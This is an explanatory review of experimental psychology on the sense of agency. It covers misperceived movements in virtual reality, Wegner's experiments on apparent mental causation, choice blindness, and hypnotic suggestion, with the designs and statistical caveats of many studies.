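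Steinicke and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, found that people could walk along an arc with a radius of 22 metres and believe they were walking straight. This arc turns the walker by about 2.6 degrees per metre, so after five metres she is nearly 60 centimetres to one side of a straight path. The muscle stimulation that Pfeiffer and colleagues used turned walkers about six times as sharply, but the walkers could feel the current. Steinicke and colleagues also found that people could turn their bodies 49% more or 20% less than the scene turned before they reliably noticed.

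People may still notice some changes below the threshold. In these tests, the participant picks one of two answers, such as whether her path bent left or right, so she would be correct half the time by guessing alone. Researchers usually set the threshold where she is correct 75% of the time. If she guesses whenever she notices nothing, then at the threshold she notices the bend on half the trials and guesses correctly on half of the rest. She also knows that her path may bend. Someone who does not suspect this might miss larger bends, but a threshold measured this way cannot show how much larger.

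### A habit of claiming control

If the question is simply "Did the computer change your movement?", the answer depends on two things. One is how well the person can tell altered movements from unaltered ones. The other is how much evidence she needs before she says that something was wrong. Suppose that two people each judge 100 altered and 100 unaltered movements. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Hits: altered movements reported as altered | False alarms: unaltered movements reported as altered | Sensitivity (d′) |
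|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 31 | 7 | 1.0 |

Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Ana's d′ is 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.00, and Ben's is −0.50 − (−1.48) = 0.98. They are about equally good at telling the two kinds of movement apart, but Ben is more inclined to assume that a movement was his, so he accepts 69 of the 100 altered movements as his own, while Ana accepts 31.

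If we counted only the altered movements that people claimed, Ben would seem much less perceptive than Ana. But his reports that something was wrong deserve more trust than hers, because he makes them 4.4 times as often about altered movements as about unaltered ones (31/7), while Ana makes them only 2.2 times as often (69/31).

In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, people steered a cursor with the hand or by tilting the whole body. The computer turned the cursor's path by between 7.5 and 30 degrees on three quarters of trials and left it alone on the rest, so false alarms could be counted. In *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling* (Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen, 2014), 12 volunteers moved a cursor without seeing their hand, and claimed as their own about half of the movements that the computer had generated. This false positive rate is high, but it would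 have been lower with a larger deviation, and it has to be compared with how often the same people claimed the movements they had really made.

Control can also be a matter of degree. In *The Neural Processes Underlying Self-Agency* (Nahab, Kundu and colleagues, 2011), 20 people wearing a sensor glove bent their fingers in a fixed order while watching a virtual hand that mixed their movements with a recording. The researchers told them only that the hand might not always do what they intended. Afterwards, participants estimated how much control they had.

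When participants had 75% control, they estimated it at 90% on average, and when they had 50%, they estimated it at 66%. At 25%, however, their average estimate was only 16%, so they did not have a general habit of claiming control. Their estimates at 0% and 100% were within five points. People seem to have pushed mixed cases towards one extreme or the other, treating a hand that mostly followed their movements as theirs and one that mostly did not as someone else's. While developing the task, Nahab and colleagues had also noticed that people with 25% control sometimes began to follow the virtual hand. Anyone who does this will see the hand match her movements closely and may think she is controlling it.

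Fribourg and colleagues replaced the recording with a second person. They had 12 pairs of people share virtual bodies whose hands moved to a weighted average of the two people's hand positions. If one person's weight was 25%, her partner's was 75%. People were good at estimating their share overall, but they overestimated it when they could predict where the virtual hand would go, and they reported some control even when they had little or none. When two people reach for the same target, each person's movement is close to what the other was about to do, so neither sees much out of place.

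### How confident people are

People who often misjudge their control may still know when they are unsure. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, the study that found no correlation between people's scores for movements and for outcomes, measured this with a throwing game. Forty people swung a hidden lever to throw a virtual ball at a target. The ball hung from a pole on a rope and swung around the pole toward the target. On each trial, people threw twice, and the screen showed one throw accurately and altered the other. They then chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence. Because they had to choose one throw, a general tendency to claim control could not affect the score.

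In half the trials, the computer altered the picture of the lever, so people saw their arm movement at the wrong angle while the ball flew as they had thrown it. In the other half, the computer showed the lever accurately but gave the ball a false path, which still hit or missed the target as the real throw would have. The researchers discarded trials where the person missed, so that success at the target could not give people a reason to prefer one throw.

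The computer made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one wrong answer. This procedure holds accuracy at about 71%, where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50% (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Because the design fixed people's accuracy, it doesn't measure how good they are at noticing interference. How well their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones could still vary.

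To measure this, the researchers worked out how sensitive a person would have to be for her confidence ratings to make sense, then divided that by the sensitivity her choices showed. A ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects all the information behind her choices, and 0 means it reflects none. The average was 0.84 for arm movements and 0.82 for the ball's flight. People therefore had a good idea of when they might be wrong, although they knew that one throw on every trial was false and were looking for it.

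The lack of a correlation between the two scores is less certain. The measured correlation was 0.06, but with 40 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.36. The researchers chose the sample size to compare averages, not to measure correlations. They also excluded 12 of the 52 people they tested because those people's choices were inaccurate or unsteady, so the scores may overstate how well people in general would do.

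### Making interference easier or harder to notice

Brain stimulation can also change how well people notice interference. Bečev, Laskov and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency neurostimulation of the right inferior parietal cortex*, stimulated an area towards the back of the right side of the brain that earlier imaging studies had linked to detecting mismatches. People became better at noticing that something else was steering a cursor when the area received a weak current through the scalp, alternating 60 times a second, and worse when it received rapid magnetic pulses.

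*Brain stimulation technique alters human perception of physical control* (Petrova, 2026) describes a task in which people guided a cursor around obstacles with a mouse and pressed a button whenever it seemed to depart from what they intended. The researchers had said that they would sometimes interfere through a phone app, but a computer program was changing the cursor's direction. Everyone was therefore watching for interference. Almost everyone recognised when they had full control, which left little room to measure any improvement in recognising it. The effect of the stimulation pulses on brain activity was visible after five minutes and gone after nine.

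In the terms of the table above, Bečev's pulses reduced hits, whereas pulses in earlier studies had increased false alarms. In *10 Hz rTMS over right parietal cortex alters sense of agency*, Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Karabanov and colleagues (2014) applied magnetic pulses to the same region in 12 people during a similar task. According to the review *The Agent Brain*, the pulses made people feel that something was disturbing movements they controlled themselves.

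The pulses may have produced both results by making the comparison less precise, since people who are unsure tend to fall back on what they expect. The computer altered two thirds of the movements in the 2014 experiment, so "that wasn't me" was a reasonable guess. In Bečev's task, interference was only occasional, so the safer guess was that nothing was wrong. This explanation is untested, and the studies also differed in another way: people received the pulses while moving in the earlier study, but before moving in Bečev's.

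### Bodies that move while the person sits still

Nielsen's participants, the people at the tablet and the redirected walkers all acted voluntarily. They knew they were drawing or walking but were wrong about where their hand or foot went. Their mistakes show that people monitor the details of their movements poorly, but not that people would fail to notice if something outside them started the whole movement. Experiments with virtual bodies come closer to testing this, because a virtual body can perform an action that the person has not begun.

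Fribourg and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kokkinara and colleagues (2016) in which people sat in a chair, moving only their heads, and looked out from a virtual body that was walking. The participants reported a sense of agency over the walking and of ownership of the body. Someone who says she felt as if she were walking still knows that she is in a chair, so her experience differs from her judgement. Brøsted's participant who left her hand still, however, made a false judgement.

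Such reports may partly reflect what people think they are supposed to feel. Scientific American's *Hypnosis Experts Cast Doubt on Famous Psychological Experiments* describes this objection to a related illusion, in which people feel that a rubber hand is their own. The psychologist Peter Lush found that people who only watched videos of the experiment gave the same pattern of answers as people who took part. They did so even when asked where the hand seemed to be, a measure researchers had considered safer because it was indirect. Haggard replied that suggestibility correlates only modestly with the illusion and leaves much of it unexplained.

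Indirect measures of agency are also hard to interpret in virtual reality. *Human bodies in virtual worlds* (Girondini, Mariano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that used them. Breaking the link between real and virtual movements strongly affected these measures, while changing the look of the virtual body had no effect. But the measures often disagreed with what people said about their agency, so the two may measure different things.

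In *Body ownership causes illusory self-attribution of speaking and influences subsequent real speaking* (Banakou and Slater, 2014), 44 people saw a virtual body in a virtual mirror. The body moved when they moved for half of them, but not for the other half. It then spoke while the participants were silent. Those whose movements it had copied tended to attribute the speech to themselves, and when they later spoke aloud, their pitch had shifted towards that of the virtual voice. People would be less likely to change their pitch than their answers to questions because they thought it was expected.

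These people had not intended to speak, so neither a motor prediction nor a preceding thought could have made the speech feel like theirs. Banakou and Slater attribute the mistake to the sense of ownership. Participants felt that the virtual body was theirs, so when it spoke, they felt that they were speaking. That would be a false positive about an entire action, but only the virtual body spoke. Nothing moved the participants' own mouths, so the experiment does not show whether they would have claimed words that their mouths had been made to say.

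## Experiments that deceive people about who acted or chose

In the false-feedback experiments, people mostly moved their own hands and saw a false picture of the result. Psychologists have also used accomplices and stage magic to mislead people about who performed an action, or about which of two things they picked. Experiments of this kind are the basis for much of Wegner's case that conscious will is an illusion.

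### A thought at the right moment

Wegner's three conditions for feeling that one caused an action are priority, consistency and exclusivity. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) illustrates them with the example of a tree. Someone looking at a branch on a windless day thinks that it is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, she would begin to feel that she was moving it. She would not feel this if the branch moved before she thought of it, if a nearby chicken moved instead, or if she saw a lumberjack move the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. The philosopher Nahmias (2005), a critic of the theory, explains that it treats the inference that one caused the movement as unconscious, so people have the feeling without reasoning their way to it.

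If the theory is right, a well-timed thought should make a person feel that she did something another person did. To test this, Wegner and Wheatley paired each of 51 students with an accomplice who posed as another student. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse, and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a photograph of about 50 toys. After about 30 seconds, the participant heard ten seconds of music, the signal to stop the cursor. Both then marked on a line how much they had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

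Participants also heard a word through their headphones on each trial. They thought it was a distraction and that their partner was hearing different words. In fact the accomplice heard instructions, which on four trials were to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. On these trials, the participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the accomplice let the participant choose where to stop.

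On average, participants rated their intention at 52 for forced stops and 56 for their own stops. Ratings for forced stops varied with when participants heard the word. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) gives averages of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Ratings were also higher when the word came 1 second before the stop, but dropped again when it came 1 second after. People who had just heard the right word therefore claimed slightly more intention for a stop someone else had forced than for stops they had made themselves.

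The figure of 56 is a reason to doubt that the scale measured authorship. Participants could stop wherever they liked on those trials, yet they marked the line only just past the middle. Neither end of the line meant "my partner did it", and because both people had been pushing the board, participants had partly caused every movement of the cursor. A participant who had no idea which of them had stopped the cursor would also have marked the middle.

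Intending a stop is also different from causing it. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had often searched the picture for the toys they heard named. If a participant was looking for the swan when her partner stopped the cursor on it, she could truthfully say that she had meant to stop there. Thirty seconds after hearing the word, she would probably have lost interest in the swan, which would explain the lower rating. She would be mistaken only if she also concluded that she had made the cursor stop.

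Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a toy's name made people steer towards it. When participants were free to stop anywhere, they stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a toy when they had just heard its name, and 7.8 centimetres from it when they had heard a word for something not in the picture. This is fair evidence that participants were not helping to produce the forced stops. But the accomplice could not always force the stop, and the researchers excluded the failed attempts, so the remaining trials may over-represent those in which the participant was willing to go along. There were only 27 to 40 usable ratings at each timing, and eight people gave usable ratings at all four timings.

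Direct replications of the experiment are hard to find. In a later variation, people tried to stop a square moving on a screen, but the computer might have stopped it instead. They claimed more authorship of the stop when the researchers had primed them with the position where the square stopped. That supports the idea that earlier thoughts matter, but again people were judging between two possible causes, themselves and the computer. A 2018 review, *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, found that only a few empirical studies gave Wegner's theory some support.

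The ratings averaged 52 and 56, so they are almost no help in working out who stopped the cursor. But participants were not confidently wrong. They knew another person's fingers were on the board, and their ratings suggest they allowed for it.

### Another person's arms

In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) made it clear who was moving. The participant wore a smock and stood in front of a mirror with her arms out of sight at her sides. A helper hidden behind her reached forward through the sleeves, so the helper's gloved hands appeared where hers would have been. The helper followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand". Some participants heard the instructions too, and others heard nothing.

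Participants then rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had consciously willed the arms to move, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The researchers averaged the answers. In the third experiment, they also asked participants whether they felt they had caused the movements.

| Experiment | What participants heard | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (33 people) | Nothing | 2.05 |
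| 1 | The helper's instructions | 3.00 |
| 2 (137 people) | Nothing | 1.74 |
| 2 | Wrong instructions | 1.77 |
| 2 | The helper's instructions | 2.46 |
| 3 (123 people) | Nothing | 1.82 |
| 3 | The instructions 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| 3 | The instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| 3 | The instructions 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
| 3 | At the same time, while tapping their own legs | 2.32 |
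| 3 | At the same time, while slightly copying the movement | 2.87 |

Hearing an instruction raised the ratings only if it matched the movement and came before it, as Wegner's theory predicts. The comparator model does not predict this for people who kept still, because they issued no command to move. Some participants made small movements under the smock without being asked, which might have explained the effect. But the instructions still seemed to raise the ratings of people who were tapping their legs, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

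But the effect was small and not entirely consistent. In the third experiment, people who simply heard the instructions along with the helper, as in the first two experiments, scored only 0.2 higher than people who heard nothing, a difference that chance could easily produce. The overall result was statistically significant because the researchers pooled this group with three others.

Every average in the table is also well below 4, the middle of the scale. Participants knew throughout that the arms belonged to someone else, and on the whole they said they had little control over them. They did not rate movements of their own arms for comparison, but those ratings would surely have been near 7. At most, having a thought that matched the movement at the right time gave people a faint sense of control that they knew was false.

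Answers like these may partly reflect what participants think the experimenter wants, so Wegner and colleagues added a physical measure in the second experiment. The helper snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist before and after the series of movements, while electrodes measured how much the participant's skin sweated. Everyone reacted to the first snap, but only people who had heard the matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second. However, the size of the reaction had almost no relation to how much control people reported (a correlation of 0.05) and was more closely related to how well they said they could anticipate the movements. Perhaps the instructions kept them involved in what the arms were doing.

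Thoughts can lead people to believe they influenced events they did not cause. In one study in *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had participants put a voodoo hex on another person. Participants were more likely to believe they had harmed the victim if the researchers had first led them to think ill of that person. In another study, people watching someone shoot a basketball were more likely to think they had helped him if they had first pictured him doing well. Both findings concern beliefs about influence at a distance, so they don't show that anyone felt they had moved another person's body.

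### Writing someone else's messages

Facilitated communication produced the opposite mistake, a false negative. Facilitators held or steadied the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard, and sincerely believed that they were helping the person to write messages. Wegner and Wheatley report that later research traced the content of the messages entirely to the facilitators, who were choosing the letters without feeling that they were doing so.

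Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced something like this with students. An accomplice rested her fingers on top of the participant's, over a "yes" key and a "no" key. The researchers asked the participant to sense the accomplice's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on her behalf. The participant then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States, and believed the accomplice heard them too. In fact, the accomplice heard nothing, so she could not have supplied the answers. Participants still answered 87% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%, and credited the accomplice with 37% of the influence on the answers.

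This is a problem for any theory that relies on motor signals alone. The students' brains had sent the commands and their fingers had moved as commanded, so there should have been no mismatch. Believing that someone else was answering was enough to reduce their sense of authorship, though they still gave themselves 63% of the influence on average. The instructions had also told them that the accomplice's muscles would guide them, so they may have given the accomplice part of the other 37% out of politeness to the experimenter. Facilitators who worked with disabled people had much stronger reasons to believe that someone else was answering, and seem to have been more completely mistaken.

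### A scanner said to insert thoughts

Psychologists led by Jay Olson used a fake machine to make people doubt that they had chosen freely. According to The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016), participants lay in a mock brain scanner after a convincing safety check and calibration. The researchers said the scanner would read a two-digit number from the participant's mind in one task and put a number there in the other. Each time, the participant thought of a number and then said it aloud, and the researcher showed that the machine had produced the same one.

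The scanner did nothing, and participants chose every number themselves. The researcher probably made the machine's supposed answer match by writing the number on a clipboard just after hearing it, using a bit of pencil lead hidden on a false thumb tip. Participants still reported less control over their choices, and took longer to make them, when they thought the scanner was influencing them.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants to describe the experience. One felt "some kind of force", and another described a voice dragging them away from a number they already had in mind. These descriptions are more than polite agreement that the machine worked. But participants may also have done the task differently. Someone who expects a machine to send her a number may wait for one to arrive instead of picking one, which would explain the slower choices. If she then says that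 the number "popped in", she may be describing her experience correctly and be wrong only about where the number came from.

The participants' judgement was also reasonable given what they saw. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a machine would rarely match a person's number by chance, and few people would suspect the researcher's thumb. The researchers excluded a few participants who doubted that the scanner was influencing them, so the results apply only to people who accepted the story.

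In *Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects*, Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to picture objects such as a balloon while receiving a very weak current to the head, looking into a stranger's eyes or feeling a stranger's hand on theirs. Before each set of trials, the researchers told participants whether anyone was trying to influence what they pictured, so that the effect of this information could be separated from the effect of the equipment or stranger. Participants reported more outside influence when the equipment or stranger was involved, even if the researchers had said that nobody was trying to influence them. What the researchers told them had a larger effect. People's reports of control over their own thoughts therefore depend heavily on what they believe about other causes, as the condition of exclusivity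 implies.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a magician's double card to hand them the face they had just rejected.

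Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) straight away. Including those who later said they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas instead, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

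Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some of the reasons could not have been the real ones. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* quotes a participant who said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

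This is better evidence of confabulation than the story of Delgado's patient and his slippers, because the researchers knew which face each person had picked. It also casts some doubt on the explanations people gave for their real choices. Those explanations may have been true, but they sounded no different from the invented ones, so a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why she made a choice.

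Participants, however, picked a face freely. The experimenter then gave them the other face, and they accepted it as the one they had picked. Choice blindness is therefore a false positive about a past choice. It doesn't show how a person would feel if something outside her had made her point to the left-hand face.

We also don't know how many participants missed the swap and how many noticed but kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, while a computer showed them pictures they had or had not chosen. Their pupils widened more after a swap whether or not they reported it, and after the experiment people admitted noticing swaps they hadn't mentioned. The researchers conclude that people notice swaps but are reluctant to report them. That conclusion may be too strong, because pupils can react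 to something a person is not aware of, and in the first experiment only 11 people supplied pupil data for unreported swaps. Each person also saw eight swaps, compared with three in Johansson's study, so they had more chances to become suspicious.

Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people accept a face they didn't choose because they trust the experimenter. Seventy-seven students chose between faces on a computer and then explained each choice by pressing one of seven buttons, including one labelled "I chose the other card". Partway through, some students saw a fake error message, and an actor came to fix it, behaving either competently or incompetently. The next time the faces were swapped, 44% of students who had met the incompetent actor pressed that button, compared with 11% who had met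 the competent actor and 13% who had met neither. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

Distrust may have made students look more carefully or complain more readily. Either way, how often people accept swaps depends on the circumstances and is not a fixed limit on self-knowledge. A general wish to please seems not to be the main reason people accept them, since earlier studies found no link between acceptance and compliance scores. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) also found no sign that social pressure was responsible, but it tested only 37 people.

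Marchant's experiment is especially useful because students could also press the button when no swap had occurred. In the group that met nobody, they pressed it after 18% of swaps and 3.1% of ordinary trials. A complaint was therefore good evidence of a swap, since it was about six times as likely after one. Acceptance was weak evidence that no swap had occurred, because students accepted 82% of the swapped faces, compared with 97% of the faces they had chosen.

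People react very differently if someone interferes with the movement they use to choose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people two faces, covered the faces with pictures of card backs, and asked each person to drag a cursor to the face she preferred. The computer could swap the hidden faces, force the cursor to the other side, or do both, in which case the person still saw the face she wanted.

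| What the computer did | Face shown | Share of trials in which people accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The preferred one | 98% |
| Swapped the faces | The other one | 77% |
| Forced the cursor | The other one | 27% |
| Both | The preferred one | 41% |

People accepted the wrong face nearly three times as often when they had moved the cursor freely as when the computer had forced its movement. This supports the idea that people detect interference with their movements better than interference with the outcome. It also counts against the view that only the goal matters, because most people rejected the face they wanted when the cursor had gone the wrong way.

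Participants rejected a face by pressing "I actually prefer the other face", so they were answering a question about preference. When the computer had done both things, those who rejected the face were right that something had gone wrong with the movement, but they misidentified which face they preferred. They rated their confidence in these rejections above 6 out of 7 on average, and when they chose again later, they were less likely to pick the face they had originally preferred.

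### Is conscious will an illusion?

Wegner and Wheatley conclude that feeling one has willed an action is not conclusive evidence that one's thoughts caused it, though they accept that the feeling and the real cause probably agree some of the time. They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that believing conscious thoughts cause actions is an error, like believing that a rabbit has popped out of an empty hat. They argue that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers the barometer and brings the storm. In a later summary, Wegner calls conscious will "an indication that we think we have caused an action".

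The experiments support the first conclusion but do not test the second. In the shared-mouse experiment, the thought of the swan came from the headphones and the stop came from the accomplice, so the thought did not cause the stop. This shows that people can feel some authorship when the causal link is missing, but not that the link is missing when someone thinks of stopping and then stops by herself. To show that, researchers would have to change people's conscious intentions without changing the unconscious processes and find that people still acted the same way, which none of these experiments did.

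Wegner and Wheatley also rely on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, whose work bears more directly on the stronger claim. Libet found that electrical activity in the brain began to change about 550 milliseconds before people spontaneously flexed a wrist, but they reported an urge to do so only about 200 milliseconds before. It looks as if the brain had decided before the person knew. Shepherd describes a rival explanation, in which the early activity is random fluctuation and the decision comes only when it crosses a threshold, at about the time people report the urge. He also cites an experienced meditator who noticed such urges after the usual brain activity and waited up to three seconds before moving. One meditator is not much evidence, and neither Libet's result nor Shepherd's two points settles whether conscious intentions cause actions.

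Shepherd's main reply to Wegner is that an experience can be easy to distort without being generally false. Experimenters can use illusions to manipulate what people see, but that doesn't mean vision is always wrong. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* adds that people tend to make mistakes about who caused an outcome when the situation is ambiguous, such as when several people might have caused it. A member of a firing squad may not know whether his bullet hit the prisoner, or even whether his rifle held a blank, but he probably knows whether he pulled the trigger.

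The same article argues that the feeling of authorship cannot depend entirely on looking back at a result, because patients can feel an intention during brain stimulation even when no movement follows. Nezu and colleagues add that inference after the event does not easily explain why sensations people cause themselves feel weaker than the same sensations with an outside cause. These findings, and the drop in acceptance when Vogel's computer seized the cursor, are good reason to think that signals from the movement itself contribute to the feeling.

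The comparison with vision answers the claim that people are generally wrong about which actions are theirs, but it does less to answer Wegner's claim about what produces those actions. Someone could be right every time about whether she raised her arm and still be wrong that her conscious thought made it rise. These experiments can measure errors about who acted, but they cannot settle whether people are wrong about what causes their actions.

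The reply also gives little reassurance about unnoticed control. When a situation is ambiguous, people can tell that they may not be the cause. Participants could see the partner's fingers on the mouse and knew that the arms in the mirror were someone else's, and they gave middling or low ratings. People have no such clue when the cause is hidden, and most of Bashford and Mehring's volunteers claimed control of the virtual hand that closed at random.

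## Hypnosis and disorders of action

Wegner's experiments mostly tried to make people claim actions that someone else had performed. Hypnosis can produce the opposite mistake, in which people disown their own actions. A hypnotist gives a person suggestions about how her experience will change, usually after an induction, in which the hypnotist asks her to relax and concentrate. Many researchers now study how people respond to the suggestions rather than whether hypnosis puts them in a trance.

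A hypnotist may tell a woman that her arm is getting lighter. She may then lift it herself but feel that it is rising on its own, in which case she is wrong about who is acting. The hypnotist may also tell her to open a window after the session and to forget being told. She may later open it, knowing that she is the one doing so, but wrongly explain that she did it because the room was stuffy.

### Movements that seem to happen by themselves

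The review *Autosuggestion* describes an experiment in which Blakemore and colleagues created this kind of mistake in hypnotised participants. Sometimes participants lifted an arm on purpose, and sometimes the experimenter lifted it with a pulley attached to the wrist. At other times the experimenter said the pulley would lift the arm but didn't use it, and participants raised the arm themselves while believing the pulley was doing it, which is a false negative. As with the students who gave an accomplice part of the credit for their own answers, a belief about who was acting seems to have weakened the sense of agency.

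But a hypnotised person knows what she is supposed to feel, so she may say she feels it just to please the hypnotist. Researchers have therefore looked for effects that are harder to fake. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) describes one such study, published by Haggard and three colleagues in 2004. Participants used a clock to judge when their finger had moved. On some trials, a posthypnotic suggestion, which takes effect after the hypnosis has ended, made the movement feel involuntary. Participants gave later times for these movements than for those they made without the suggestion, and their estimates were more like those for a finger that someone else had moved. This comparison covered only the timing of the movement, so it did not measure intentional binding.

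In *The Power of Suggestion*, Lush, Caspar and colleagues (2017) did measure binding. They recruited 18 people who had scored in the top 11% of 266 people tested for response to suggestion, and later 14 people with medium scores. They hypnotised the participants, suggested that after a handclap their finger would move onto a key involuntarily, and then ended the hypnosis. Participants pressed the key whenever they liked, with or without an earlier handclap, and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. In other blocks, the experimenter pulled the finger onto the key with a loop of fabric. Participants rated how involuntary the presses felt, from 0 to 5, and used a clock to judge when the press or the tone had occurred.

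| Response to suggestion | How the key went down | Involuntariness | How much earlier the tone seemed than a tone heard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 people) | Free press | 0.7 | 131 ms |
| High | Press after the handclap | 3.3 | 69 ms |
| High | Experimenter pulled the finger | 5.0 | 51 ms |
| Medium (14 people) | Free press | 0.3 | 120 ms |
| Medium | Press after the handclap | 0.4 | 118 ms |
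| Medium | Experimenter pulled the finger | 4.9 | 84 ms |

After the handclap, the highly suggestible people felt that their presses were largely involuntary, and their judgements of the tone shifted about half as much as when they pressed freely. The same suggestion changed neither the ratings nor the timing of the medium group. This result would have been hard to fake, because someone pretending would have had to guess that their judgements of the tone ought to change, and then move them by about 9 degrees on a clock face that the dot circled in 2.56 seconds.

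The table includes only ten of the 18 highly suggestible people. The researchers excluded seven who had rated at least one block after the handclap as fully voluntary, and one whose timing was erratic. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether people who feel that an action is involuntary also judge the timing of its effect differently. But it means that the suggestion failed to last in more than a third of a group chosen for responding well to suggestions. In a further analysis that included nearly everyone, the shift in the tone shrank by 19 milliseconds for each extra point of involuntariness.

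The highly suggestible people also became less consistent about when they had pressed the key. Lush and colleagues think this happens because people discount their own intentions when they believe they have none. If the brain uses the time of the press to help estimate when the tone occurred, a vaguer impression of the press will shift that estimate less. The smaller shift is therefore good evidence that the suggestion changed something besides what people said, but it does not directly measure how much agency they felt.

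It is also uncertain whether the presses were as voluntary as free ones. Lush told Medical Xpress (2017) that the study could not settle this, though he interprets them as "voluntary actions that are experienced as involuntary". People's behaviour supports his interpretation, since they waited for the dot to go round at least once, as instructed, and then chose when to press.

The evidence from brain recordings is less clear. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Decoupling movement from the feeling of will* summarises a 2015 experiment in which a posthypnotic suggestion removed the feeling of control from movements that people started themselves. The early brain activity that Libet had measured still came before these movements. But *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements*, an imaging study of highly suggestible people, found that when a suggestion removed the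 feeling of control, the supplementary motor area was less closely linked to the areas that carry out movements.

Lush and Dienes favour the "cold control" theory, in which the person still intends the movement but has a false thought about that intention. A rival theory holds that hypnosis weakens deliberate control, so the movement is more like a triggered habit. If that were right, the feeling of involuntariness would be partly accurate. Lush and Dienes reply that much evidence shows people using deliberate control to respond to suggestions.

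### Forgotten suggestions and invented reasons

In the nineteenth century, the German physician Albert Moll told a hypnotised man to take a flowerpot from the window after he woke, wrap it in a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did all this. When asked why, he said that the plant had needed warming, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with himself for having such a bright idea.

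If the man was sincere, he had done what someone else wanted and taken it for his own plan. Or he may have remembered the instruction and been playing along. Kihlstrom, in *Posthypnotic amnesia*, explains that people forget hypnosis because of a suggestion, not spontaneously, the way they forget much of what happens around them during sleep. Someone who reports no memory is therefore also doing what the hypnotist wanted. Wagstaff, Parkes and Hanley (2001), in *A Comparison of Posthypnotic Amnesia and the Simulation of Amnesia*, call the scientific status of this forgetting unclear.

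One way to test whether hypnotised people are playing along is to see what they do when they think the hypnotist will never find out. In a 1954 experiment by Fisher, 13 hypnotised people were told to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". Nine stopped when the session seemed to have become an informal chat, and seven of those nine started again when the hypnotist hinted that the experiment had resumed.

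Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, suspected that Fisher's participants had taken the instruction to apply only during the experiment. They told 17 excellent hypnotic subjects that for the next 48 hours their hand would rise to their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". Another 14 people, who could not be hypnotised, were told to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. With one exception, the hypnotist did not know who was pretending. The important test took place in the waiting room, where a secretary used the word casually while arranging appointments and payment.

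Five of the 17 hypnotised people touched their foreheads when the secretary said the word on both days, and none of the pretenders did. On the second day, all but one of the pretenders responded when the hypnotist used the word in the corridor, moments after ignoring the secretary. They were performing for him, while the five seem to have been responding to the word. However, the difference between five and none was only just statistically significant, and the secretary, the only observer, knew which group some of the participants were in. Two hypnotised people also said later that they had noticed themselves behaving oddly in response to some signal.

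The other 12 hypnotised people did not respond consistently to the secretary, so the suggestion did not compel them. A posthypnotic suggestion also seems no stronger than an ordinary request. In a later experiment, hypnotised people given a suggestion to post a card every day sent more cards than pretenders did, but no more than people the researchers had simply asked to do so.

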